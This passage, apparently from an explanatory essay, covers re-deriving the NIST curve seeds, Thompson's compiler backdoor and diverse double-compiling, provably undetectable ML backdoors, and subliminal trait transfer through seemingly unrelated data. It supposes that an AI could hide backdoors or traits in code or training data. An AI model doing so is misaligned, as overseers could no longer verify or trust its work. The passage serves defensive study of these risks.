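People had a similar doubt about the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web. A hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, turns a 20-byte seed into numbers that define each curve. Anyone could repeat that step, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation and could have tried many until one produced a curve it knew how to break. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* describes several kinds of weak curve that mathematicians have discovered, so the NSA might have known of another. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that Dual EC gave people a reason to suspect the agency.

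The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for the original phrases.

The NIST elliptic curve seeds did not come from phrases. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the story that the seeds came from a joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. Leaving out the story may have helped, just as a blind re-derivation keeps a person from following someone else's mistake. But articles about the joke were public, so Claude may already have known about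 it.

The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. For P-256, the most important of the curves, the clock showed 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program tried 20-byte candidates in turn, and the 1,842nd became the published seed. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes reimplementing the procedure and getting the same seeds. This was a guided re-derivation, and it was easy once the starting times were known.

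The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were skipped. Valsorda allows for this by supposing that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and 16 is 2⁴, so the agency would have had about 30 bits of free choice, compared with the 70 bits needed for the most specific attack that critics had proposed.

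Thirty bits still allow someone to choose among about a billion curves, so the discovery cannot rule out a secret weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion. Valsorda cites an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that such a weakness is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for so long. The case against a backdoor therefore rests on both the re-derived seeds and more than 25 years of failed attacks.

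Reading the standard could not have settled the question, because the seeds look equally random whether they came from a joke, a clock or a search for weak curves. Re-deriving them cleared the NSA of the main suspicion. Nobody can re-derive the Q in Dual EC without knowing how the NSA made it, and the agency said only that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

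A programmer who rewrites an AI's code still needs a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code has none.

Thompson's altered compiler detects two programs. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it translates the source code of the compiler itself, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete them from the source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler will still produce another altered compiler.

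Rewriting the password program might not help either, because the backdoor is in the compiler. It could still work if the compiler recognises what the rewritten program does.

David A. Wheeler described a remedy in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling, and it requires a second compiler that someone else wrote. Suppose the suspect compiler supposedly translated itself from its own source code. The check has three steps:

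1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler.
2. Translate the same source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will not match the suspect, because the second compiler produces different instructions from the same source code. But the first step's compiler was built from the suspect's source code, so it should translate any program exactly as an unaltered version of the suspect would. The compiler from the second step should therefore be identical to the suspect. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations and the second compiler does not, the compiler from the second step will differ from the suspect.

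The comparison works because a given compiler always produces the same output from the same source code. If a compiler wrote the current date into its output, for example, the two files would differ even if neither contained an attack. The second compiler can have many faults, as long as they don't affect this translation and it doesn't contain the same hidden attack. That is a reasonable assumption about compilers from unrelated teams, but not if the same AI wrote both.

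Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to several compilers, including the widely used GCC. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. People still have to read the source, since both versions will contain any backdoor written there, but after a match, reading it can reveal what the compiler does.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

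Human auditors with a short time limit found planted flaws in machine-learning research only about half the time. A trained model is even harder to inspect than research code, because its behaviour comes from a huge table of numbers, called weights, that no person wrote.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

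One version of the attack uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain digits form a valid signature on the rest of the application, and changes its answer if they do. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce such digits, so nobody else can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, however many they test. Someone who studied the model's internal workings might still notice the check.

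A second version passes even that inspection. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method requires. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no feasible test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester has all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as much of cryptography does. It covers two simple kinds of model, not the large language models in use today.

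A computational reproduction would not expose this backdoor. If the bank repeated the training with the company's random numbers, it would get the same model with the same backdoor, and the match would be falsely reassuring. If it used its own random numbers, this backdoor would disappear. The random numbers are a free choice, so whoever repeats the work has to choose them again. Training the delivered model a little more is not a safe substitute, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

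People can sometimes remove a backdoor without training a new model or knowing whether a backdoor exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for a few secret pairs, one of which is 20 and 22. Instead of asking for 20 + 22, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 22 − 7. She then asks for the sum of the results, 27 + 15. The attacker cannot predict these questions, so the program will rarely answer them wrongly. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely.

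The method works only on tasks whose answers follow a suitable pattern, as sums do. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for several classes of such tasks, including those whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line formula. Nobody has shown that writing essays or proofs has such a pattern.

### Traits in data that looks unrelated

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu summarise the experiments in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that had learned to behave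 badly also passed on that behaviour, even after the team had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

A shared starting point helps explain this, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the geometry. In a model with only two weights, both starting at 0, acquiring a preference for owls could move the teacher to (1, 0), and training on the teacher's numbers could then move the student to (0.1, 0.3). Most of the student's movement is unrelated to owls, but it still reduces the distance to the teacher from 1 to about 0.95. If the student had started from different weights, a move in the same direction might not have affected its animal preferences.

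Rewording does not necessarily remove the trait. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models rephrase ordinary sentences without changing their meaning, and a second model discarded unfaithful versions. Training on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the teacher and student were always the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the result on a different model with a preference for tigers.

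Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The preference also largely vanished when the student's standing instructions changed. In one test, the student named wolves about 50% of the time with the instructions used in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

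Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the training method matters but argue that LoRA is not essential. After training on about 26,000 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Other ways of restricting the training also strengthened the effect. So did more data, and with far more of it, even training all the weights passed on the preference. Transfer between different base models was weak, and subtle clues in the text may explain the cases others have reported.

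Reading the data usually fails to reveal the trait, but a computer can sometimes recover it. In theory, no other instruction fits the teacher's data as well as the one that produced it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that makes the teacher model most likely to write the data. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while having another language model propose instructions from examples never did. The search sometimes worked even when training a student on the data had no effect. All of these tests were on simple preferences, so they do not show that the method would expose a carefully disguised trait.

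### Training again from independent data

To re-derive a trained model, a laboratory would have to train a new one from independent data, with its own random numbers and a starting model that the AI had not influenced. It would then have to use the new model instead of the old one. Wheeler's kind of comparison would not work, because two honest training runs with different random numbers produce different weights. Comparing the two models' answers would not help much either, because a well-made backdoor changes the answers only on inputs that nobody but its maker can find.

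Having a copy of the same AI reword its data does not make the data independent. A person's rewording should remove more of the hidden content, but none of these experiments tested that. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data comes from and testing the model that produced it, rather than trusting data because it looks harmless.

Even data that people wrote can carry an AI's preference if the AI selected it. Feng and colleagues study a technique that starts with existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It measures how much an instruction such as "You love owls" would strengthen a teacher model's preference for the better answer, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. The teacher writes none of the data, but a student model trained on the selected pairs can still acquire the trait in the instruction. For data to be independent of an AI, the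 AI must not have written it, reworded it or chosen which parts to keep.
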